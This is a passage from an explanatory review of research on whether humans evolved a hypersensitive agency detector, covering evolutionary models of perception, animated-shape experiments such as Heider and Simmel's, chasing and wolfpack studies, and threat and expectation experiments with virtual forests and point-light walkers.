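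With one task, an accurate rule became the most common in only 8 per cent of the simulations, usually because the best quantities happened to lie near one end. The figure rose to 12 per cent with 5 tasks, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. With two tasks, the result depended on how much their payoffs overlapped. Accurate rules became the most common in about 10 per cent of simulations when the overlap was almost complete, 91 per cent when it was about half, and all of them when it was about a tenth.

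Even the winning perceivers in these simulations have limited accuracy, because they see only two colours, but the division between those colours follows the real order of the quantities. This result depends partly on the assumption that similar quantities have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues accept that no rule would have an advantage if payoffs were random. The two camps reach different results partly because they assume different payoffs, and the smoother payoffs seem closer to those in nature.

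The other assumption is that perception stays fixed when goals change. If the frog could see the pools one way when laying eggs and another when hungry, it could have a separate distortion for each purpose. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute this assumption. In the three experiments of *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), models fitted to people's decisions favoured simple perceptual representations when a simple strategy was enough for the task, and complex ones when it was not. Perception may therefore adjust its level of detail to the task. But the interface theory would need a larger change than that, and someone who stops looking for firewood and starts looking for a weapon still sees the same stick.

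Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, also argues that Hoffman's argument works only under very restrictive conditions. He considers, among other complications, information that is useful only in combination. For example, neither the direction of the wind nor the direction in which a patch of grass is moving means danger by itself, but grass that moves against the wind may well have an animal in it. A creature that perceived each fact only as good or bad would lose the information it needs to combine them. A changing environment can also favour accurate perception. In the model in Angelucci et al.'s *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, organisms with partly accurate vision generally did better than their rivals, even those that used the same amount of information.

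Berke and colleagues had only simulations. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies a proof. In his model an animal sorts states of the world into a limited number of internal labels, keeps the same labels for every task, and estimates from the label what each state is worth for the task at hand. Giving two states with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ a label of their own to share adds an average error of

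*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂) × *D*,

where *D* is the average squared difference between what the two states are worth across all the tasks. If no task treats them differently, *D* is zero and merging them does no harm. If some tasks do, merging always does some harm, and an animal with enough labels does best to keep the states apart. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions an animal needs but never reduce it. With a single task, the model gives the result that Hoffman expects.

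So selection favours exactly the distinctions that an animal's tasks require. It may not be strong enough to produce all of them, because confusing two states does little harm when one of them is rare or *D* is small. In some of Dalla Riva's simulations, the animals had enough labels for every state. Perfectly accurate labelling spread to about 65 per cent of the population when every pair of states differed clearly, but stayed near zero when some pairs hardly differed.

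### The leopard and the landslide

These results can be applied to the category of agents. An animal whose only defence was to flee would do best to run from leopards and landslides and ignore deer and falling leaves. It would need only two categories, "dangerous" and "harmless", and would gain nothing from knowing that leopards are agents and landslides are not.

Now suppose its descendants also hide from predators and stalk prey, so they have to decide whether to keep quiet and out of sight. Doing so helps with a leopard, which would otherwise come after them, and with a deer, which would otherwise run away, but makes no difference to a landslide or a leaf. Deception also works on the leopard and the deer but not on the other two, since a bird that feigns a broken wing can lead a leopard away from its nest but cannot divert falling rocks. The table shows how many of the four cases an animal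 can get right if it has to treat everything in a category alike.

| Categories | Whether to flee | Whether to keep out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard and landslide; deer and leaf | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Leopard and deer; landslide and leaf | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Leopard; landslide; deer and leaf | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All four separate | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

If its decisions all have equal stakes, an animal limited to two categories should group things by danger when most of those decisions are about fleeing, and by responsiveness when most are about hiding and stalking. An animal that hides but never hunts can manage with three categories, because it has no reason to tell a deer from a leaf.

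In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) worked through every possible case in a world of this shape, with four equally likely states and 15 ways of sorting them. Having more categories did not guarantee better decisions. In 12 of 207 comparisons, the sorting with fewer categories allowed perfect decisions on a task while the one with more led to errors, because it grouped together states that the task required telling apart. But a sorting that kept all of another's distinctions and added new ones did better in 90 of 135 comparisons and equally well in the other 45. The coarser sorting in such a pair can do better only if making distinctions uses resources, such as the energy needed for a larger brain. The fleeing animal might group leopards with landslides solely to save those resources.

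The animal in the last row of the table separates all four things and makes no mistakes, yet it need not have a category that includes both leopards and deer. Showing that selection favours telling things apart therefore does not show that it favours the concept of an agent. The broader category becomes useful when the animal meets something new. If it has learned that leopards and deer both react to noise, and sees that a wild boar moves as they do, it can keep quiet near the boar without first learning about boars.

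The category that emerges in this way is also narrower than the category of agents, because it covers only things whose responses affect what the animal should do. A plant that turns slowly towards the light can stay in the same category as the leaf.

This is compatible with a detector that often gives false alarms, since an animal may sort leopards and landslides correctly when it sees them well and still bolt at a rustle. According to Dalla Riva, catastrophic errors increase the pressure to distinguish the relevant states. False alarms are common because missing a predator is worse than fleeing from nothing, and this imbalance may therefore also help to keep the category accurate.

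### Does an evolved detector undermine belief?

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how evolution produced it. One such argument is that people believe in spirits because an agency detector prompts them to, and that selection shaped this detector to aid survival rather than to produce true beliefs. On this argument, people would believe in spirits whether or not there were any, so the belief is unjustified unless it has other support.

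The inference that selection is indifferent to truth because it favours survival is weak. The philosophers John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths argue that truth and survival are not rival aims, since organisms often survive by getting things right. They think this reply protects common-sense beliefs about the surroundings, and by extension scientific ones, but not religious beliefs. Leopards fit their account well, because a leopard detector could help people survive only if it responded to the presence of leopards.

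A useful perception can be false in its details. A commenter at Leiter Reports recalls an example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, which gives it a margin of safety. If the animal shortens all distances in proportion, its estimates are wrong but still track the real distances, so it can tell which of two predators is closer.

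An alarm can be connected with the facts and still be a very poor reason to believe that a predator is there. Of the 404 alarms raised by the observer who leaned towards yes, only 8 were real. If someone ends up with a justified belief that the leopard is there, the justification comes mostly from the second look.

A second look seldom settles whether a spirit is present. An alarm is evidence of a spirit only if it is more likely when a spirit is present than when none is, and the story about predators gives no reason to expect this. If the debunking argument succeeds, it therefore removes one source of support for belief in spirits, but it does not show that the belief is false or undermine other reasons for holding it.

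The philosopher Michael Murray argues against the claim that people would believe in God whether or not God existed. Many theists hold that without God there would be no universe, and so no people to believe anything. A debunker who assumes otherwise has assumed part of what is in dispute. This is a fair defence of belief in a creator, but it gives undecided people no reason to trust the agency detector. It also does little to defend belief in forest spirits and ghosts, because few people think they created the universe.

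Barrett and the philosopher Kelly James Clark defend religious belief more directly. They follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that people should trust the beliefs their natural faculties produce until they have grounds for doubt. Some rule of this kind seems unavoidable, because people have to trust memory and sight before they can check anything. But if an agency detector is hypersensitive by definition, that seems to be grounds for doubting it, at least where the evidence stays ambiguous. The disagreement between religions is a further ground, since a faculty that leads different peoples to believe in incompatible gods cannot be reliable about the details.

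This version of the debunking argument also has as its first premise that an agency detection device exists, which some critics of the theory deny. Nor can the argument apply to agents in general, because it explains the device by the real predators that hunted human ancestors. Hoffman faces a similar difficulty on a larger scale, since he uses evolutionary theory, which rests on observations of organisms, to argue that perception does not reveal reality. In *There will never be a theory of everything*, he replies that scientific theories are provisional and can lead to their own replacement. That may justify using evolutionary theory in order to move beyond it, but someone who doubts only spirits does not need to move beyond it.

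## Experiments with moving shapes

Psychologists often use films of simple moving shapes to study what makes something look like an agent. A triangle has no face or limbs, so if people see it as an agent, they must be responding to how it moves and what is around it. Experimenters can control both exactly, which they cannot do with a natural event such as a rustle in the grass.

### The film of 1944

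Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. To make the film, they cut the shapes out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and moved them slightly between exposures. In their summary, the large triangle fights the small one and wins, then chases the disc around inside the "house". The disc gets out, and it and the small triangle shut the large triangle in. The large triangle comes out and chases them twice around the house. After they leave, it breaks the walls.

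All the participants were undergraduate women, who saw the film twice. Heider and Simmel asked the first group, of 34, to write down what happened. Of these, 33 described the movements as the actions of living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student wrote about a solid triangle entering a rectangle, but was calling the triangle "he" by the end of her account.

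Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, so only the first group's answers can show whether people see agents without prompting. The second group's answers show how far people agree once they are looking for persons. All but one of the 36 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Thirty-three said the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted shelter, and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman.

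Viewers did not treat everything that moved as an agent. The door moved too, but they always saw a shape moving it. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the triangles and the disc also moved by themselves at other times, whereas the door moved only when something was touching it. In their view, people would have seen the door pushing the large triangle if the door had moved alone elsewhere in the film and the triangle had not.

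A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards, with the same instruction to think of the shapes as persons. All but two did so, but their stories varied much more. In the reversed film the large triangle travels in front of the two small shapes, and the viewers who said which shapes were responsible for this disagreed. Four, who had generally described the triangle as timid, cautious or guilty, saw the small shapes chasing it. Five saw it leading them, and one of these five described it as a businessman trying to sell them his house.

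### Whether the viewers were wrong

Heider and Simmel deliberately moved the large triangle after the disc, one exposure at a time, in a sequence they themselves described as a chase. The viewers understood this, so the film is not a clear case of over-detection, even though cardboard has no goals. Similarly, someone who says that a puppet is angry has usually understood the puppet show. The students would have been mistaken if they had believed that the triangle itself was angry, but nobody asked them whether they believed that. Heider and Simmel wrote that they wanted to find out how people's interpretations depend on what they see, and that they were not concerned with whether those interpretations were correct.

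More recent films have the same limitation. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* revisited the 1944 finding with 66 participants and 32 new videos that were designed to depict social plots.

The 1944 experiment also lacks a false alarm rate, because it did not include a film of shapes drifting aimlessly. Heider and Simmel's result of 33 hits out of 34 is therefore compatible with very different levels of accuracy and bias. If 2 out of 34 viewers had reported agents in an aimless film, *d'* would be about 3.5 and *c* about −0.2, so the viewers would be excellent at telling the films apart and would barely lean towards yes. If 30 out of 34 had reported agents, *d'* would be only 0.7 and *c* would be −1.5, a very strong leaning towards yes.

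### One dot on an empty screen

A film with several characters and a plot contains too many cues to show which of them matter. In *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object* (2000), the psychologists Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman used one small object on an empty background. The object moved in a straight line, then changed speed, direction or both, and kept moving. Participants imagined they were looking at a particle through a microscope and rated it from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). The larger the change in speed or direction, the more alive the object looked. An elongated object looked less alive if it did not point along its path.

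These cues all involve what the review *When shapes are more than shapes* calls self-propulsion, meaning that the object changes its motion although nothing touches it. The object then seems to an observer to have its own supply of energy. Szego (2009) reports in *An Investigation into the Motion Cues Eliciting a Perception of Animacy* that people also judge faster objects to be alive more often than identical slower ones.

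The impression weakens if something else could have caused the change. An experiment in *motion context and animacy* repeated the single-dot experiment with a stationary rectangle added. When the dot changed course just as it reached the rectangle, observers tended not to see the change as intentional, even if the dot left in a direction that no real bounce would produce. This fits Darwin's guess about his dog and the parasol.

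So people's judgements resemble a reasonable inference from effects to causes, and people do not treat every odd movement as a sign of life. The dot's path did not match a real bounce, however, which suggests that the inference is rough.

Ratings like these leave it unclear what people are judging. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that ratings of life rose and fell with ratings of intention. They concluded that seeing a moving thing as alive may require attributing at least a minimal mind to it. If that is right, "alive" on their scale partly means "trying to do something", and a participant who gave a guided missile a 6 might not have a false belief about missiles.

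A rating on its own also cannot show that somebody is too ready to see agents, because self-propulsion is good evidence of agency in some places and poor evidence in others. Most small things that swerve indoors without being hit are animals, but few are in a gale or under a microscope. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jittering in water, and he had to check that ground-up minerals did the same to rule out that the motion was a sign of life.

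### How directly a wolf must chase

Experimenters can measure chasing more objectively, because they know whether one shape is following another. In *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl asked people to watch moving discs and say whether there was a chase. In some displays one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", while the rest moved at random. In the most direct chases, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep. In others, its heading varied randomly by up to a certain angle to either side. People were good at spotting nearly direct pursuit and got worse as the maximum angle grew.

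A wolf can stray a good deal and still be dangerous. If its heading is equally likely to be anywhere within an angle θ on either side of the sheep, its average speed towards the sheep, as a fraction of its full speed, is

sin θ / θ, with θ in radians.

"The psychophysics of chasing" (Gao, Newman and Scholl, 2009) reports experiments in which one moving disc, the "wolf", chased another, the "sheep". The wolf's heading varied at random within a set angle either side of the direct line to the sheep. On average, its progress towards the sheep was 95 per cent of the distance it travelled for an angle of 30 degrees, 83 per cent for 60 degrees and 64 per cent for 90 degrees. When participants steered the sheep themselves, they had most trouble escaping wolves of intermediate directness, because they noticed the direct ones in time to avoid them and the very indirect ones made little progress towards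 the sheep.

An interactive wolf of this kind meets the broad definition of an agent because it has a target and changes course when the target moves. Overlooking it is therefore a miss, and misses were common in these displays. This counts somewhat against the idea that people report agents on the slightest evidence, but doesn't refute it. Participants had to identify which disc was chasing which, and someone might feel that the whole screen was full of living things and still fail to pick out the wolf.

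Whether people detect an agent also depends on what they see as a single object. An animal is seldom attached to a larger lifeless thing, and van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016), in *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, tested whether visual perception relies on this fact. They compared displays in which the wolf and sheep were separate discs with displays in which they were connected to other parts of the scene. They concluded that people detect chasing between whole objects. A pursuer that looks like part of something bigger is therefore easier to miss.

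### Shapes that only point

In displays of the "wolfpack" effect, at least part of the impression is false. Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl described the effect in *The wolfpack effect* (2010). Participants steered a green disc away from a white disc that was chasing it, among six other white discs that moved at random. The screen also contained seven white darts shaped like arrowheads. In half the trials the darts always pointed at the green disc, and in the other half they stayed at right angles to it. Participants were told to ignore the darts, but they escaped less often when the darts pointed at their disc.

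A dart that moves at random while pointing at somebody seems to be chasing them, although it is not. The impression is only partly wrong, because the dart does turn whenever the green disc moves. Darts at right angles to the disc respond just as precisely but do not look like hunters. Whether people see a hunter therefore depends more on which way a thing faces than on whether it is reacting to them. Relying on this cue is usually sensible, since most animals face the way they are going, but the cue is easy to fake.

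In another of their 2010 experiments, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl measured whether people avoided shapes that faced them. Groups of randomly moving shapes pointed at the participant's disc in two quarters of the screen and sideways in the other two. People indifferent to this would spend half their time in each kind of area. When the shapes were white discs with two red "eyes", people spent 46.9 per cent of their time where the shapes faced them.

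Šimkovic and Träuble (2014), in *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*, repeated this task with 41 students. With the eyed discs the figure was 50.4 per cent, so there was no avoidance. With darts it was 47.8 per cent, about 0.4 seconds less than half of a 17-second trial. They suggested that participants may have kept away from the pointing darts because those darts seemed closer, rather than because they seemed to be hunting. In the original displays each dart turned about the notch at its back, but people see the middle of a dart as lying further forward. When a dart swung round to face someone, its apparent middle therefore moved slightly towards them.

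To test this, Šimkovic and Träuble moved the point around which the darts turned. They estimated that the avoidance would disappear if this point moved forward by about a fifth of the distance from the notch to the nose. That matched where participants placed the middle of the darts in other tasks. The explanation is convincing for darts, but the result with eyed discs is less certain. Participants in the disc experiment heard no warning sound when they touched a disc, and Šimkovic and Träuble suspect that they were not trying hard enough for an effect to appear.

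The effect has some later support. In *Animacy & Action* (van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl, 2016), people played a game of collecting dots of food with a cursor. They did worse when darts turned to face the cursor, even though the darts were irrelevant to the game. If those darts also turned about the notch, people may again have been reacting to a small movement towards the cursor.

### Seeing and reasoning

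The HADD theory proposes a fast mechanism, so it matters whether people see agency in a shape or work it out afterwards. The review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) describes the impression of life as fast, automatic and irresistible, and attributes it to specialised visual processes that evolved because they helped animals survive. Scholl and Gao had made similar claims years earlier. Šimkovic and Träuble objected at the time that the wolfpack results do not support these claims, because judging distance and keeping away from nearby objects would produce the same behaviour.

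Ratings cannot show whether people see intention in a moving shape or infer it. Someone who rates a shape 6 out of 7 for intention may have had a vivid impression or may have thought about how animals usually move. One check, which van Buren and Scholl call the blindfold test, is to describe a display in words to people who never see it. If their ratings follow the same pattern as those of people who saw the display, the pattern does not require vision.

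Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, compared ratings with performance. In the first of two experiments, 187 people watched a triangle move along a random path for ten seconds. Two dots near a corner or along one side looked like eyes. Some participants rated how much the triangle seemed like a live animal, and others rated how intentional its movement was. Both ratings were generally higher when the triangle moved in the direction its "eyes" implied it was facing. The path was random in every condition, so the position of the dots was enough to make random movement look more purposeful, although a higher rating does not show that participants believed the triangle had a purpose.

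In the second experiment, 22 people each judged 720 three-second displays. In half of the displays a triangle chased a green disc, so Kawabe could measure sensitivity and response bias separately. If facing the disc made the other triangles look like chasers, the real chaser should have been harder to find, but there was no detectable difference. Kawabe concludes that the higher ratings in the first experiment came from reasoning.

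That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was small and designed to detect only a large effect. The chase was also unusual, because the chaser followed the disc's path 1.5 seconds behind. At a speed of 6.5 degrees of visual angle per second, it was almost 10 degrees behind on a screen area only 14 degrees wide, so much of the time it would not have been heading for the disc.

Still pictures provide better evidence that people see animacy rather than infer it. Animate and inanimate things usually differ in shape and texture, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to animacy or to those features. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* (2026) reports experiments with pictures closely matched on such features, and the results suggest that vision registers animacy itself. People may therefore see some signs of life directly and infer others. The inferences fit better with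 Willard and Russell-Wilks's view that people attribute minds slowly and with effort than with the idea of a detection device that responds instantly.

### Comparing people with an ideal observer

A stricter test compares people's answers with the best answer that the evidence allows. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum worked out a way to do this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Planning starts from a goal and finds an efficient route to it. Inverse planning starts from the route and asks which goal would have made it efficient. By Bayes' rule,

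P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal).

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people films of a figure moving through simple mazes with several possible goals, and stopped the films at various points to ask how likely each goal was. They compared people's answers with those of a model that judges each goal by how likely it makes the figure's path. For example, if the figure walks around the end of a wall towards a tree, the detour is likely if it wants to reach the tree and unlikely if it wants to reach a rock on the near side. The model's answers were very close to people's, especially when it allowed for the figure changing goals. People therefore use the shape of a path to infer goals roughly as they should.

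The agreement doesn't show whether people over-detect agency, because the model could only explain the figure's movement by a goal, such as the tree or the rock. It did not include the possibility that the figure was drifting.

People's attention is also limited, which the basic model ignores. Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019) added limits on vision, memory and attention to the model in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*. Their version searches the whole display at once for movements that look goal-directed, then selects some of them and infers what the agents intend. This resembles Barrett's sequence, in which a device picks something out and theory of mind interprets it. But the search need not be hyperactive, and a person with limited attention could overlook agents without any bias against seeing them.

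In *Inferring the intentional states of autonomous virtual agents* (2014), Peter Pantelis and colleagues compared people's answers with the truth and with a model. They programmed agents that moved around a simple two-dimensional world, collecting food and meeting one another. Unlike the triangles of 1944, these agents chose their own movements according to programmed goals. At any moment each agent was attacking, exploring, fleeing or gathering food. Participants had to say which, and the program recorded the agent's true state. People's answers corresponded well to the true states and to each other.

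Pantelis and colleagues also built a Bayesian model and fitted it to the agents' real states, not to people's answers. Yet it predicted people's answers better than it predicted the real states. People and the model therefore tended to make the same mistakes, probably because the movements were ambiguous. An exploring agent that happens to head towards another may look like an attacker even to an unbiased observer. The experiment could not test how accurately people judge whether something is an agent, because everything that moved by itself was one.

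The ideal observer model can measure that kind of error only if it includes the possibility that there is no agent. Suppose a dot moves one square at a time in any of four directions, and there is one object it might be trying to reach. An agent steps directly towards the object 80 per cent of the time, while a drifting dot does so 25 per cent of the time. Each direct step then multiplies the odds that the dot is an agent by 0.80 / 0.25, or 3.2.

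| Direct steps in a row | Probability of an agent if 1 dot in 100 is one | Probability of an agent if 1 dot in 2 is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 76% |
| 2 | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 97% |
| 4 | 51% | 99% |

Someone who reports that a dot is an agent after two steps is right if half the dots are agents but far too hasty if only one in a hundred is, at least if missing an agent is as bad as reporting one that isn't there. People who volunteer to watch moving shapes may reasonably expect the shapes to be doing something, so they would see agents more quickly in a laboratory than in the woods. To show over-detection, experimenters would have to mix aimless dots with purposeful ones, tell participants how common each kind is, and find that they still report agents more often than the ideal observer. Judgements of randomly moving figures provide the false alarms for this comparison,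 and some researchers have also collected such judgements from people under threat.

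## Experiments with noise, threat and empty forests

If natural selection made people quick to see agents because overlooking a dangerous one could be fatal, then frightening people should make them quicker. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this prediction in six experiments at the University of Amsterdam with 233 people, most of them students. Every experiment included trials with and without an agent, so the researchers could count both misses and false alarms.

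### Frightened people and walking dots

Four of the experiments used a walking human figure made of 12 white dots that moved like the joints of a real walker. Half of the displays contained this figure. In the other half, the same dots moved in the same way but from scrambled positions, so they no longer formed a figure. Another 48, 96 or 192 moving dots served as visual noise. Participants watched each display for two seconds and said whether they had perceived a human agent. In the other two experiments, they had to pick out purposeful movement among shapes, or a man's voice saying a Dutch number in a burst of white noise.

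| Source of threat | Comparison | Task | People recruited | Overall leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of snakes, guns and knives | Pictures of skydivers and fireworks | Walker | 30 | No agent |
| Pictures of snakes, guns and knives | Pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches | Walker | 33 | No agent |
| Harsh orchestral music by Penderecki | Gentle music by Grieg | Walker | 31 | No agent |
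| Penderecki, for one group only | Grieg, for another group | Walker | 63 | No agent |
| Penderecki | Grieg | Purposeful shapes | 45 | Agent |
| A dark basement in virtual reality | A virtual desert | Voice | 31 | No agent |

Threat did not reliably shift answers towards "agent" in any of the six experiments. Some of the threats were weak. For example, participants found the guns no more alarming than the dirty toilets. But the virtual basement did frighten people. Their anxiety there averaged 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 in the desert, yet if anything they reported fewer voices in the basement.

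Except with the moving shapes, participants were biased towards saying that no agent was present. Half of these trials contained an agent, so a response bias of zero would have produced the fewest errors. Their caution made participants miss agents they could have found. Across all six experiments, they also reported an agent in 26.1 per cent of the trials without one. Maij and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "hypersensitive" is the wrong word.

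Their finding about threat is less secure than their finding about caution. They chose sample sizes to detect a fairly large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. The threats were also unrelated to the task, since a picture of a snake does not make it more likely that a human figure is hidden among some dots. In a 2014 experiment by Hoskin, Hunter and Woodruff, threatening pictures did lead people to hear speech that was not there, but only if they had an anxious temperament.

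Maij and colleagues found something similar when they combined questionnaires from 130 of their participants. People who agreed with statements such as "I often fear for my own safety" were slightly more inclined to report agents, and threat did not strengthen this link. They checked five traits, so the link may be due to chance. If it is real, a lasting expectation of danger may matter more than a brief fright.

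### Purpose in random movement

The task with the moving shapes was modelled on Heider and Simmel's film. Participants watched six-second clips and said whether the shapes were moving intentionally. They said yes to 96.2 per cent of the clips in which shapes pursued goals, such as chasing one another, and to 10.3 per cent of the clips in which shapes bounced off each other and the walls according to the laws of physics. When the shapes moved at random, they said yes to 55.1 per cent.

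That last figure is the best evidence of over-detection in the six experiments. It fits Lisdorf's suggestion that people are too ready to see intentions, rather than too ready to see physical agents. If we count both kinds of purposeless clip together, the percentages give a *d'* of about 2.2 and a *c* of about −0.7, a clear bias towards answering yes. Maij and colleagues describe the bias as small and close to zero. They calculated it from each person's answers, with a correction that pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which may explain some of the difference.

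However, the random clips were not completely random. The researchers kept the shapes apart so that they would not seem to pass through each other, but shapes that never collide can look as if they are avoiding each other. The researchers also sped up the clips to make the task harder, and faster objects tend to look more alive. The bouncing shapes moved just as much, but each change of direction had a visible cause, and few people saw any purpose in their movement.

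The frightening music made people slightly worse at telling purposeful clips from purposeless ones, but it did not make them say "intentional" more often. It also made the purposeful movement seem more hostile, raising the average rating from 6.56 to 7.02 on a nine-point scale from positive to negative. Fear may therefore change what people think an agent wants more than whether they think there is one.

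### What a safe laboratory can test

Error management theory predicts a leaning towards the less harmful error only where one error does more harm than the other, and neither error harmed the participants in Amsterdam. Maij and colleagues accept this as a limitation, but they also report a reply from Ryan McKay, who has argued that cautious behaviour need not involve false beliefs. In his view, a bias can be detected only when both errors are equally harmful, because otherwise anyone who weighed the stakes sensibly would say yes more often, with or without a built-in bias.

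Which of these is right depends on what HADD is supposed to be. If it is a fixed readiness to detect agents that evolved because missing one could be fatal, it should operate in a safe room too, just as people jump at a loud noise in a cinema. In that case the results count against it. The defence works best if people instead adjust their readiness to the danger they are in, because experiments in a safe laboratory could not reveal this. But sensible caution would produce the same adjustment, so this version of the theory makes no distinctive prediction and gives little reason to add a special device.

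### Expectation in place of a detector

People who overlook agents in a laboratory may still hear footsteps in an empty house. Marc Andersen, a researcher at Aarhus University, explains this by what they expect to hear. His article appeared with replies from other researchers, among them Sasaki and Cohen (2017), in *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*. He drew on predictive processing, also called predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience according to which the brain constantly predicts what the senses are about to deliver. Andersen applies it to agents roughly as follows:

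1. The brain has several possible explanations for a sight or sound, such as a person or a tree stump. Each has a prior probability, which depends on experience and on what other people have said.
2. Each explanation predicts certain sensations. Any mismatch with the actual sensations is a prediction error.
3. Prediction errors carry more weight when the senses are reliable. In darkness or mist, a mismatch counts for little.
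4. The person consciously perceives whichever explanation has the highest probability after the brain has combined the prior with the weighted evidence.
5. A closer look brings new evidence and usually corrects a mistake. If the person cannot or does not look again, the mistake may last.

Suppose two people walk past a tree stump. In clear air, what they see is 20 times as probable from a stump as from a person. In mist, it is only twice as probable. One walker had put the odds of meeting a person there at 3 to 1 in favour, and the other had put them at 3 to 1 against. By Bayes' rule, each should give the following probability that the stump is a person:

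| | In clear air | In mist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a person | 13% | 60% |
| Expected no person | 2% | 14% |

Only the walker who expected company and is looking through mist would see a person. Expectation can also make a walker miss a person who is there. If a person is twice as likely as a stump to produce the sight in the mist, the walker who expected nobody still puts the chance of a person at only 40 per cent, and sees a stump.

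This calculation also applies to things that aren't agents. Andersen gives the example of someone whose shoe bumps into something in the dark. They would probably experience it as a snake if they were in a snake pit and as a stone if they were in a quarry. He proposed testing this by asking people to look for tumbleweed in a virtual world that contained none. On his account, poor visibility should make people mistakenly see tumbleweed as well as agents, whereas HADD predicts an excess only of mistakenly seen agents.

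He also thought his account explained a result that was awkward for HADD. In experiments by Michiel van Elk and colleagues, people decided whether a noisy picture showed a face or a house. HADD suggests that they should choose "face" more often as the noise increases, but they did not. On his account, this was because the pictures contained equal numbers of faces and houses, so participants had no reason to expect more of either.

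The calculation leaves out how serious each error would be, which can change what people do without changing what they perceive. Andersen's account is therefore compatible with people weighing minor errors against serious ones when they decide how to act, but it conflicts with the further claim that the seriousness of an error makes people perceive an agent when one is unlikely to be there.

### Testing expectations

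In 2019 Andersen and three colleagues had people look for beings in a virtual forest that contained none. Those who expected to meet beings reported many more than those who did not. Poor visibility also increased the number of reports, but by much less. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen later adapted the design, and their paper *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (2024) counts these results as evidence for the central prediction of Andersen's account.

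An empty forest has the opposite limitation to Heider and Simmel's film, which had no aimless shapes. It contains no beings to find, so participants cannot score hits or misses, and the experimenters cannot separate sensitivity from response bias. A person who presses the button may have seen a figure, or may have believed the experimenter, who said there were figures. In a separate 2024 study, Piotr Szymanek and three colleagues hid voices in noise and found that expectation and noise affected whether people detected them. Unlike an empty forest, a task with real voices can show whether low expectations make people miss agents.

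Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, used the walking dots again. They told some of their 74 participants that 75 per cent of the displays would contain a walker, and told the rest that 25 per cent would. The true figure was 50 per cent for both groups. Each participant judged 160 displays with 24, 48, 96 or 192 dots of visual noise.

People who expected more walkers said yes more readily at every level of noise. The gap between the groups was widest in the heaviest noise, where average values of *c* differed by 0.53. Andersen's account predicts this. The 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study before the halfway point did not show the effect, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

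The gap was nevertheless smaller than it should have been if people had fully used what they were told. An ideal observer who believes that a proportion *p* of the displays contain a walker would set the cut-off at

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d'*.

With a *d'* of 2, the ideal response criterion is −0.55 for someone told that 75 per cent of displays contain a walker and 0.55 for someone told 25 per cent, a gap of 1.1. The ideal gap grows as the walkers become harder to see. Participants may have distrusted the instructions after watching many displays, or given them little weight from the start.

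Noise also made people more inclined to say no, whatever they had been told to expect, which neither theory predicts. As Szymanek and colleagues point out, this counts strongly against a device that reports agents whenever the evidence is ambiguous. It is also a problem for a simple version of Andersen's account, in which someone who believes that three displays in four contain a walker should rely more on that belief as the dots become harder to read, and so say yes more often. Perhaps people thought they were being asked whether they had definitely seen a walker, and said no when they could not make one out.

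Szymanek and colleagues also acknowledge that, in the heaviest noise, some participants may have seen nothing useful and guessed according to the percentage. If so, expectation changed their answers without changing what they saw. A group that knew the true figure of 50 per cent would help to distinguish such guessing from a change in perception.

### Hostile beings in the mist

The 2024 forest experiment dealt with the main weakness of the Amsterdam studies by making the threat come from the agents themselves. Participants walked for five minutes along a path through a dark, foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they felt they had detected one of the beings said to live there. A recording told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, without changing how many beings either group should expect. The researchers had 199 participants after excluding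 people who had guessed the experiment's purpose.

About 65 per cent pressed the button at least once. The group that expected hostile beings pressed it 4.89 times on average, and the other group 3.08 times. The difference was in the direction HADD predicts, but it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = .060). A second analysis, better suited to counts, gave the same *p* value.

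Because a non-significant result does not show that threat has no effect, Szymanek and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data ruled out any effect large enough to matter. They had set the smallest difference of interest at 0.92 button presses. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.19, so they could not rule out a difference of that size or larger. The interval also excludes zero, so a comparison of averages suggests a real difference, although their main test, which compared ranks, narrowly missed significance. The averages are sensitive to a few people who pressed the button very often, including one who pressed it 61 times.

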